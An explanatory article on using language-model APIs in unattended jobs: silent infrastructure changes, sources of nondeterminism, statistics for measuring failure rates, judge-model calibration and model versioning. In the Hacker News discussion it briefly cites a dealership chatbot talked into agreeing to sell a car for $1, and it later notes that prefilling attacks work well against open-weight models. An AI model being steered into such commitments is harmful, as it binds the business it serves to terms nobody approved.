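# Building software on language models: unpredictable failures, silent model changes and unattended jobs

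## What a developer depends on when software calls a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the passage so far, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The strongest models need more hardware than most companies own, so developers usually reach them over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). The developer's program sends a request to an endpoint (a network address together with a model name) and receives the text some seconds later. Companies known as providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the models and charge by the token.

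In code, calling a language model takes a few lines and looks much like calling a database. Developers therefore tend to treat the model as another dependency, a component that someone else maintains and their program cannot work without. This approach works within limits, and developers need to know roughly what those limits are.

Suppose a medical research group keeps a database of clinical studies. Every night a program collects 2,000 abstracts, the short summaries that open biomedical papers. It sends each one to a model with a fixed set of instructions and asks for a record in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The record has fields for the treatment, the condition, the number of participants, whether the study assigned them to treatments at random, and the main result. The program writes the record to the database. By morning researchers are searching the records, which nobody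 has read first. Work that runs this way, without a person reading each result before somebody uses it, is called a background job.

### What maintainers normally promise

The maintainers of an ordinary software library, such as one that converts dates between formats, promise roughly four things. They document what output each input produces. The code for a given version number stays fixed, so version 2.3.1 will do the same thing tomorrow as it does today. The library reports failures as errors that a program can recognise. The maintainers also give notice of changes, often through semantic versioning, a convention in which a change to the first number means that existing programs may break. Maintainers sometimes break these promises, but developers agree that a breach is a bug.

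Model providers make similar promises about part of what they sell. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI promises to avoid breaking changes to its web interface, client libraries and model families "whenever reasonably possible". It also warns that outputs vary by nature and that behaviour can change between snapshots, the dated model versions that a provider promises not to replace under the same name. It advises developers to pin one snapshot and run their own tests. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to several models or hosting companies, announces changes to its own API, but the providers add and remove models independently. These promises cover the form of the request and the reply, but not whether the participant count in the reply matches the one in the abstract.

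Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes failed requests, which return an HTTP status code in the 400s or 500s, from successful ones, which include a field giving the reason the text ended. A response cut off at its length limit counts as a success, as do a refusal, in which the model or a safety check declines the request, and the occasional reply with no content. A nightly job that checked only the status code would record all of these as finished work.

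### Spolsky's law

In programming, an abstraction is a simple interface that hides complicated machinery. The programmer Joel Spolsky described how abstractions fail in his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), published on the site Joel on Software. His main example was TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of a cruder protocol, IP, which sends data in packets that can vanish, arrive out of order or arrive garbled. TCP checks the packets, puts them in order and gets another copy of any that are lost or garbled, so programmers who use it can forget about IP.

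TCP usually hides an unreliable network by resending lost packets, but resending does not help if the network cable has been cut. On an overloaded hub, only some packets get through, so TCP still works but very slowly. The user then notices the network that TCP was supposed to hide. Spolsky generalises from this in his law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when a component's hidden workings affect its user, who must then understand them. Spolsky therefore complains that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning".

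Most of the leaks that Spolsky collected show up as slowness or outright failure. Two logically equivalent database queries can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, which the programmer notices and investigates. Another of his examples is harder to notice. A mail system kept its users' forwarding instructions on a remote disk as though the disk were local, and when the disk went offline while new mail was arriving, the system failed to forward a few messages. Leaks in a language model are more often hard to notice in this way, and they can start in any of several places between the program and the chip.

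### The path of one request

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | What the caller can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and settings | The developer, or the vendor of a ready-made one | Everything in one's own; in a vendor's, whatever the vendor exposes |
| Gateway (optional) | Forwards the request to a model or hosting company | The gateway company | Whatever routing details the gateway reports |
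| Router | Assigns the request to a group of servers | The provider or a cloud host | Usually nothing |
| Safety classifier | Checks the subject and can block or redirect the request | The provider | On some APIs, a refusal and its category |
| Model weights | Hold the numbers, learned in training, that produce the token probabilities | The provider | The model name in the reply |
| Token sampling | Picks each token from those probabilities | The provider, with a few settings open to the caller | The text; sometimes the probabilities |
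| Serving hardware | Does the arithmetic | The provider or a cloud host | At most a code that marks a change in the system |

The research group's harness is perhaps a page of its own code, and the group can read every instruction in it. Many developers instead use a ready-made harness, which its vendor can change while they depend on it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality in the spring of 2026 to three such changes, which affected its programming tool Claude Code and its kit for building agents. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. On 16 April it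 added an instruction to limit the text between tool calls to 25 words, and broader testing later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so a job that called the model directly would have run as before. Providers also host harnesses. OpenAI's developer changelog for 30 October 2026 records a new default in its Agents API, which now compacts a session's context in the background.

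Once the request reaches the provider, a router picks the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, where they got worse answers. The bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Sticky routing, which sends the later requests of a conversation to the server or model that handled an earlier one, concentrated the harm on some users while others saw nothing wrong. The misrouted share also depended on which service the developer's code called. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

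A safety classifier is a separate automatic check that can block or redirect a request because of its subject. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a refusal category named "bio" and warns that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger it, so a job that reads biomedical abstracts might have one about a dangerous virus refused while the others go through. A developer can arrange a fallback, which sends the request to a second model after the first has failed or declined; the reply then includes the name of the model that produced it.

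The model's weights are the part least likely to change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to not changing the weights behind a model ID. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts an alias, which it can point to a different version over time. The router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same. When a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

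Sampling is hard to separate from the hardware it runs on, as the rest of the 2025 episode shows. To choose a token, Claude's sampler keeps the most probable candidates, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the sampler should take the top candidate. In December 2024 Anthropic found that on Google's TPU chips the sampler occasionally dropped that candidate at temperature zero. Some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and they gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens, which returned wrong results only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number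 of requests a server processes together). The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A separate misconfiguration in the same weeks put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The weights stayed the same throughout, and so did the model name in developers' code. Some services do give the caller a sign of such changes. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts describes a "seed" parameter, which asks the system to repeat its random choices on a best-effort basis, and a reply field called "system_fingerprint", which developers can use to monitor changes in the backend. A new fingerprint shows that the backend changed, but the developer still has to find out whether the answers got worse.

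### Lost packets and wrong answers

Developers disagree about whether any of this disqualifies a model as a component, and both sides cite TCP. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers already behave unpredictably, for example in the order in which threads run or the moment at which a program reclaims memory, and programmers control this with checks one level up. For a model, the checks would be detailed specifications, tests on the output and feedback loops, some of which would involve a person. A commenter called dimtion made the same case on the forum Hacker News, in the discussion of *LLMs Are Not a Higher Level of Abstraction*, by lelanthran (2026), arguing that developers deliver websites over mobile networks even though those networks constantly lose packets.

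Another commenter there, distalx, replied that a lost packet does known and contained damage. The system times out, drops the connection or asks again. A model can write code that compiles perfectly but does the wrong thing, with consequences that distalx called infinite. Others objected that network errors are not inherently minor. A commenter called harrall wrote that a corrupted packet could order a space probe to burn all its fuel, and that only the protections engineers have added prevent it; by the same logic, a model cannot delete a production database unless someone gives it access. In return, distalx offered the example of a car dealership's chatbot that had agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Someone replied that no car changed hands at that price, which rather supports the objectors.

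The objectors have the stronger argument about damage, since one bad reply can at worst produce one bad row if the research group lets its job only insert rows. Errors are harder to detect, however. A TCP receiver can detect a bad packet without understanding the message, because it compares a checksum (a short number computed from the data) and looks for gaps in the numbering. The sender still has the original, so it can send the same data again. The nightly job has nothing comparable. If a record gives 120 participants and the abstract gives 210, the record is still valid JSON with a plausible number in the right field, and the only way to catch the error is to check the abstract. Asking the model again produces a new answer, which may well repeat the misreading. Haldar calls the strategy "especially straightforward" for programming, where one can run the code to check it. That seems right,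 but there is no such quick test for facts extracted from prose. Wheeler, in *Some notes on the unreliability of LLM APIs*, also reports from practice that an outright API error is "not so bad" and that bad output that arrives normally is more troubling.

### The comparison with compilers

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor. Some developers expect prompts to replace code much as the C language replaced assembly, the notation closest to the processor's own instructions, so that nobody will need to look at the code underneath. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, rejects the analogy. A compiler can choose registers or rearrange a loop, but it must preserve the program's meaning. A request in English to fix a login bug leaves open what the bug is and what would count as fixed.

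Trail of Bits then tried a request whose English was unambiguous. The company's engineer gave three leading models of late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) a C function that adds one to an integer and asked for a Python version. All three returned the obvious translation. In C, adding one to the largest integer that fits has an undefined result, and the program may wrap around or crash, while in Python the integer just gets bigger. None of the models caught this difference. In a messier case, Vendetect, the company's plagiarism detector, crashed for an outside developer. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash but left the program producing no output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS treats as identical by default.

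Martin Fowler, a software writer quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, points out that a Fortran function compiled a hundred times shows the same bugs every time, whereas a stored prompt offers no such assurance. The same source code can compile to different files, which is why the field of reproducible builds exists, but the commenter kibwen noted in the lelanthran discussion that these differences come largely from timestamps and file paths that end up in the file, and they do not change the program's behaviour. They are therefore weak support for those who defend the analogy between language models and compilers by saying that compilers vary too.

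Still, repeatability may be the wrong goal. In the integer test, three different models gave the same answer, and a model frozen to give identical output would make the same omission every time. The developer lacks a specified relation between input and output that anyone could use to show a result is wrong. Trail of Bits concedes that even the integer function has no exact translation unless one knows what its author intended. *I still care about the code*, an essay on Fowler's site, suggests that adding enough scaffolding to make these models predictable might remove what makes them valuable. In the nightly job, that would be the ability to read an abstract however it is written.

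### Controls that providers leave out

Sruly Rosenblat, in an article that O'Reilly republished, partly blames unreliability on the interface, because models produce more information and accept more control than providers pass on to developers. For example, providers limit access to the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the candidate tokens. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 in the field for random assignment, the research group would want a person to look at that record. Rosenblat says Google returns logprobs for only the top 20 candidates, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists an option for including them, so the claim about OpenAI may be out of date, or true only of some models.

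Rosenblat also wants wider use of constrained decoding, in which the software rules out, at each step, any token that would break a given set of rules. Providers mostly offer it for JSON, the format the nightly job needs. Developers have also lost prefilling, which let them write the opening words of the model's reply. Anthropic supported it until its Claude 4.6 models. The large providers show only summaries of a model's reasoning, although the full text could reveal whether the model misread the abstract or made an error only at the last token. OpenAI also supplies an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which a program can pass from one turn of a conversation to the next.

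Rosenblat grants that some of providers' reasons for withholding these features are legitimate. Logprobs and full reasoning make it easier for a competitor to train a cheaper model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Hiding the reasoning reportedly also lets the model reason uncensored, which providers want for safety. One study found that prefilling attacks work very well even against the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download. Rosenblat answers that the classifiers that already screen prompts could also screen prefilled text, and that providers could offer the extra controls on a separate endpoint for advanced users.

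The article doesn't measure how much these controls would improve reliability, and there is reason to expect only a modest improvement. Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a record but not its truth, and a model can assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong participant count. But when the main difficulty is telling wrong records from right ones, even a rough signal of doubt is useful, and Rosenblat argues persuasively that providers choose not to supply one. A research group that wants these controls back can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it must then maintain the router, the sampler and the hardware itself.

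## Measuring how often a model call fails

Before the research group relies on its nightly job, it needs to know roughly what share of the 2,000 records will be wrong. Checking one night's output by hand gives a first estimate. But the same abstract can produce a correct record one night and a wrong one the next, even with the same instructions, so the group has to know where this variation comes from before it can design a test.

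### Why identical requests give different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. The sampler draws tokens at random, and one different token can change everything after it. Setting the temperature to zero, where the API allows it, or sending a seed removes only part of the variation. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random draw, and the probabilities can still shift slightly between runs.

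Those shifts come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model does an enormous number of these additions for every token. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two candidates are almost tied.

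*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the varying order of addition to the batch size. Each core of a graphics chip (GPU) can do a whole sum alone when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums between them and adds up the parts, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers assume instead that the order varies because the cores finish their work unpredictably, but the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

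To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between answers doesn't necessarily mean one is wrong. The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that they added numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

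Making output repeatable this way is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that one request needing repeatable output forces the whole batch through the slower code, which cut the server's output by 56% in its test. The method has spread to SGLang, a widely used serving program, whose deterministic mode LMSYS describes in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always gave one.

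Prefix caching, like batching, can make identical requests produce different answers. It saves time by reusing a server's calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests that varied only this setting, with requests sent one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, so that no request shared a batch. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. With it on, the small model Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. In a separate arithmetic test, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. The nightly job sends the same instructions with every abstract, which is the pattern that prefix caching is designed to speed up.

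The research group cannot change any of this on a commercial API, but it can measure the result. Suzuki (2026) did so for a task much like the group's in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. The models read public documents about blood glucose meters and returned a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki tested seven current models through two services each, for a total of 14 deployments. Suzuki sent each deployment 70 prompts five times a day for two days, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. One prompt asked whether a study had used at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on one day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times.

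Eight of the deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it. The other two ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero. On the first day, it changed its label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Amazon's service. When reasoning was turned down, label changes became more common in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels changed overnight, which a test done in one afternoon would have missed. The passages cited as evidence changed more often than the labels. Opus 5.5, called through Anthropic's API, changed its label on 11 prompts and its cited passages on 23.

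Suzuki also served an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, in batch-invariant mode, and all 700 outputs over two days matched exactly. With the mode off and eight requests running at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, although the label changed on only 5. Using the mode made the run 18% longer. Suzuki measured agreement between runs and did not check whether the labels were right.

### Sensitivity to wording

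Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as run-to-run variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave 15 models from three companies five paraphrases of every task. Most of the models performed well when the researchers made their tools fail or renamed fields in the data. The models differed widely in their sensitivity to paraphrase, and the latest ones were modestly better. This seems surprising, since a reworded sentence should be easier to handle than a broken tool.

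The largest effects come from small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested models with one to eight billion parameters. For five of them, they moved the instruction away from the sentence to be classified. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points in all ten combinations of model and short-text task. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, which fell from 75% to 28%. The same change made little difference on longer reasoning questions.

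Stronger models are more consistent when a prompt is reworded, at least when the answer is clear-cut. *CombEval* (2026) compares counting problems with reworded versions of the same problems. Some models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, gave fewer correct answers on the reworded versions, while the accuracy of the newest and strongest models fell less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. On open-ended tasks, scores can vary widely with wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's creative output is, and under six wordings of one prompt the mean score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored higher under four of the wordings and Astra under the other two. With only ten responses to each rewording, some of this variation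 is probably noise.

Extracting a participant count is more like the counting problems than the creative task, so a good current model will probably still do it reliably if the instruction is reworded. The group should still treat its instructions as part of what it is testing, and repeat the test whenever someone edits them.

### Defining a failure and choosing the inputs

The group first has to decide what counts as a failure. If an abstract reports that 210 people enrolled and 198 completed the study, either number could be the participant count. If it gives no number, the correct value is an empty field, and a plausible guess is an error. The group also has to decide whether one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. Refusals, empty replies and cut-off records also count as failures, because they leave the database without the record. If the group leaves them out, a model that refuses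 the hard abstracts will look better than one that attempts them.

The best place to check for failures is the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, which scored each attempt by the state of the records afterwards. Many failed attempts had made valid changes to the records and ended normally, so the model's closing message didn't reliably show whether the work was done. For the nightly job, the group can compare the stored row with a correct one, which also catches mistakes in its own code.

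The test inputs should come from the work itself. The group might draw abstracts at random from the past year and add a separate set of rare cases, such as abstracts that report two trials, count eyes or hospitals instead of people, or correct an earlier paper. It should calculate the failure rate separately for each set, because the rare cases are far more common in the test than in real use. It should also test on abstracts that nobody used while writing the prompt, since a prompt tuned on a test set will score too well on it.

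Somebody then has to write down the correct answers, preferably before seeing the model's, because even experts rely too heavily on automated suggestions, as Suzuki notes. Two people working separately will catch some of each other's mistakes. Published tests can contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a popular set of simulated customer-service tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Measured accuracy rose significantly on the 26 sound tasks. If all 24 errors had been wrong answer keys, a model that handled every task correctly would have scored only 52%. A group trying to show a failure rate below 1% needs a test set with far fewer errors.

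### Repeated runs, pass@k and pass^k

Running each input several times distinguishes consistent failures from occasional ones. If the model misreads an abstract in every run, repeating the call won't help, and the instructions or the model must change. If it misreads the abstract in one run out of ten, a single test will usually miss the problem.

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where a check can identify a successful attempt, such as code with a full set of tests. The nightly job has no such check, so pass^k matters more for the group. If a model gets each record right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a researcher comparing eight studies has a 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66 chance that all eight records are correct. The same arithmetic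 applies to jobs with many steps.

To estimate the two measures, run an input n times and count the c successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 8 of 10 runs on one abstract are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only correct runs, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Every choice of three contains at least one correct run, so pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. The formulas assume that nothing left over from one run affects the next, so the group should delete the test row between runs.

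A model's average success rate over many inputs isn't enough to calculate its pass^8, because the failures may be concentrated in some of the inputs. Suppose a model always gets half the abstracts right and gets each of the others right 90% of the time. Its average is 95%, but its pass^8, averaged over the abstracts, is about 72%, compared with 66% if every abstract had a 95% chance. The gap can be much larger in real tests. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every task had had that same chance, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of the tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 10.9%.

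With Opus 5, a developer could list the kinds of task that fail and send those to a person. Qwen3.8-27B fails less predictably, so a developer using it would need a way to recognise a good attempt. A single average hides this difference, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

### How many trials a claim needs

Even if a model makes no errors in n trials, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises by more than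 half.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The approximation is poor for very small samples, where the exact figure is better. Suzuki calculates that after five identical runs, the chance of a change per run could still be as high as 45%. If no labels change across 70 prompts, up to 4.2% of prompts could still be unstable.

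A rate of 0.1% would mean two wrong records a night, which a research group might well accept. The calls are affordable, since Suzuki's whole commercial experiment cost about $1,291, but one person would need 250 hours to write down correct answers for 3,000 abstracts, at five minutes each. Many groups will settle for showing that the rate is below 1%, which allows up to 20 wrong records a night.

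Comparing two versions of a model is also expensive. Suppose that the current version gets 98% of records right and the group wants to notice if a new one gets only 96%. It chooses a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real fall of this size four times in five. With p1 and p2 for the two success rates, the number of trials for each version is:

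n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The first bracket is about 7.85, the second is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 1,140 trials for each version. Detecting a fall to 97% instead takes about 3,820 per version. A test with 100 examples per version would usually miss the fall to 96%. Anthropic found the 3% drop in Claude Code, mentioned earlier, only after broader testing.

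The group can often use fewer trials by giving both versions the same abstracts and looking only at those where exactly one version fails. If the new version fails on some abstracts that the old one handled, and never the reverse, six such cases are enough for a significant result, and about 400 abstracts would give the same 80% power. In practice the new version usually also handles some abstracts that the old one failed on, so the saving is smaller, and there is no saving if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

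All of these figures assume independent trials. Running 300 abstracts ten times each gives 3,000 results, but these hold much less information than results from 3,000 different abstracts would, because an abstract that fails once is likely to fail again. With m runs per abstract and a correlation r between runs, the usual correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 results hold about as much information as 545 independent ones. Li and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at each task together. The research group should spend most of its budget on new abstracts and repeat perhaps a hundred of them over several days to see how stable the answers are.

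### When the test inputs differ from the real ones

The calculations apply only to the kind of input the group sampled. Suppose the group tests the model on abstracts of 3,000 ordinary drug trials and finds no errors, but in real use 2% of abstracts report two trials at once, and the model mixes up their numbers 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.6%, or about 12 wrong records a night, although the test seemed to rule out more than two. Testing another 3,000 ordinary drug trials would not reveal these errors.

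A model's performance on one kind of work can be a very poor guide to its performance on another. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on retail and car insurance tasks, using the same testing software and the same style of scoring for both. The model succeeded in 69% of attempts at the retail tasks and 8% of attempts at the insurance tasks. A developer who had tested only the retail tasks would have overestimated the success rate on the insurance tasks by a factor of roughly eight.

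Random sampling solves this on average, but it measures each rare type poorly. If 1% of abstracts count hospitals instead of people, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of them, and 30 clean results rule out only a failure rate above 10% for that type. The separate set of rare cases lets the group measure each type's failure rate, multiply it by that type's share of real abstracts, and add up the results. The shares have to come from real data, and they change. After a new disease outbreak, journals could publish many studies of a kind that was rare when the group built its test.

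### When a model does the scoring

The group can compare participant counts with simple code. The main result is harder to compare because differently worded answers, such as "reduced mortality by a third" and "relative risk of death 0.67", can mean about the same thing. Reading every answer is slow, so developers often ask a second model to mark each one right or wrong, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

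Any automatic scorer can be faulty, even a few lines of code. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their scoring program looked for the answer at the start of a reply or of its last line. When they asked the models to reason before answering, measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 70–90% to 10–20%, and most of the loss disappeared when they corrected the scoring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between prompt format and scoring method, which made one model's results vary by 56 points. Even the three setups that worked properly differed by 2 points, as much as the fall from 98% to 96% that the group is trying to detect.

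A model used as judge adds errors of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. In their main example, these are 90% and 70%. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report:

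measured accuracy = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ)

This judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is higher. A true accuracy of 50% is measured as 60%, while in the group's comparison, 98% is measured as 88.8% and 96% as 87.6%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and the results are noisier. With these figures, the sample-size formula gives about 11,300 trials per version, ten times as many as with perfect scoring.

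This judge's mistakes also make it harder to test for rare failures. Even if all 3,000 records were correct, the judge would mark about 300 as wrong, and a person would have to read those. It would also pass 30% of the real errors, so even after the person had cleared every false alarm, the group would need about 4,300 trials with no confirmed errors, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

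Lee and colleagues correct the average with a formula from medical testing:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction turns a measured 88.8% back into 98%. The developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples, and uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. Lee and colleagues find that a calibrated judge beats human labelling alone only in some conditions, which the nightly job does not seem to meet. By their variance formula, calibrating this judge with 1,000 human labels would leave a margin of about 3 points either side of 98%, however many records it then scored. Using the same labels to measure the rate directly would give a margin of 0.9 points.

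A judge may also treat two models' answers differently, which can distort a comparison between them. Suppose the new version is as accurate as the old one, at 98%, but phrases its results in an unfamiliar way, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 88%. If the group applies the old correction, the new version appears to score 94.7%. A larger test would only make the group more confident in the false result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case. On university-level biology questions, judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. Using one calibration for both led to a confident choice of the worse model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before trusting a comparison, but this requires much of the labour that the judge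 was supposed to save.

The judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are written. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two equivalent prompts for a judge on ten questions, with 20 trials of each, and the majority verdict changed on several questions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests models as content moderators, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut one small model's false alarm rate from 97% to 33%. That model, Llama-3.1-8B, is old and weak by current standards, so the group should expect better from a recent one, but it still has to check. A simple test is to take a few hundred records that people have confirmed as correct, introduce errors into half of them, such as a reversed result or a drug moved to the control group, and count how many the judge catches. Invented errors are often easier to spot than real ones, so the group should add every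 real mistake it finds to the test.

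## Choosing a model version and tracking what changes behind it

The failure rate that the research group measures applies only to the model version it tested. If the provider later puts a different model behind the same name, the old rate does not measure how often the new model fails. The group needs a name that will keep referring to the same model, and it needs to know how long that will last.

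### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot keeps the same weights for as long as the provider offers it, while an alias moves to newer versions. According to the changelog for its Gemini API, Google switched the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A program that used the alias changed models twice in four months without any edits to its code.

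An alias saves work, and the newer model is usually better on average. An alias therefore suits a chat tool whose users read every answer and complain about bad ones. The group should pin a snapshot for the nightly job, because nobody reads its records before they enter the database, and a new version could fill it with records of unknown quality before anyone noticed.

It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed version. OpenAI puts a date in the names of its snapshots, as in "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", and leaves it out of the alias. Anthropic has dropped the date from its newer names, so "claude-opus-4-6" looks like an alias but refers to fixed weights. Google Cloud, which sells the Gemini models separately from the Gemini API, listed "gemini-2.0-flash" as an alias for "gemini-2.0-flash-001". In the same table, "gemini-2.5-pro" was both the alias and the version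 it pointed to.

The model behind a name can change even when the name includes a version number. The Chinese company DeepSeek put a new model behind the name "deepseek-v4-flash" on 31 July 2026, according to its *Change Log*. The new model had the same architecture and size as the preview it replaced, but different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. DeepSeek also replaced the model behind "deepseek-v4-pro" on 13 August and the one behind "deepseek-flash" on 17 October. Each time, it told developers to keep using the same name to get the latest version.

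### How long a version lasts

Providers retire their snapshots too, partly to free computing capacity for new models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page give minimum notice periods. Google and DeepSeek announce retirements in their changelogs, with varying notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists Google's latest announcements. The terms in early December 2026 were as follows.

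| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with a 404 ("not found") error | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail on the standard API | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
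| Google (Gemini API) | Varies | In recent cases, go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026, rerouting from 1 December |
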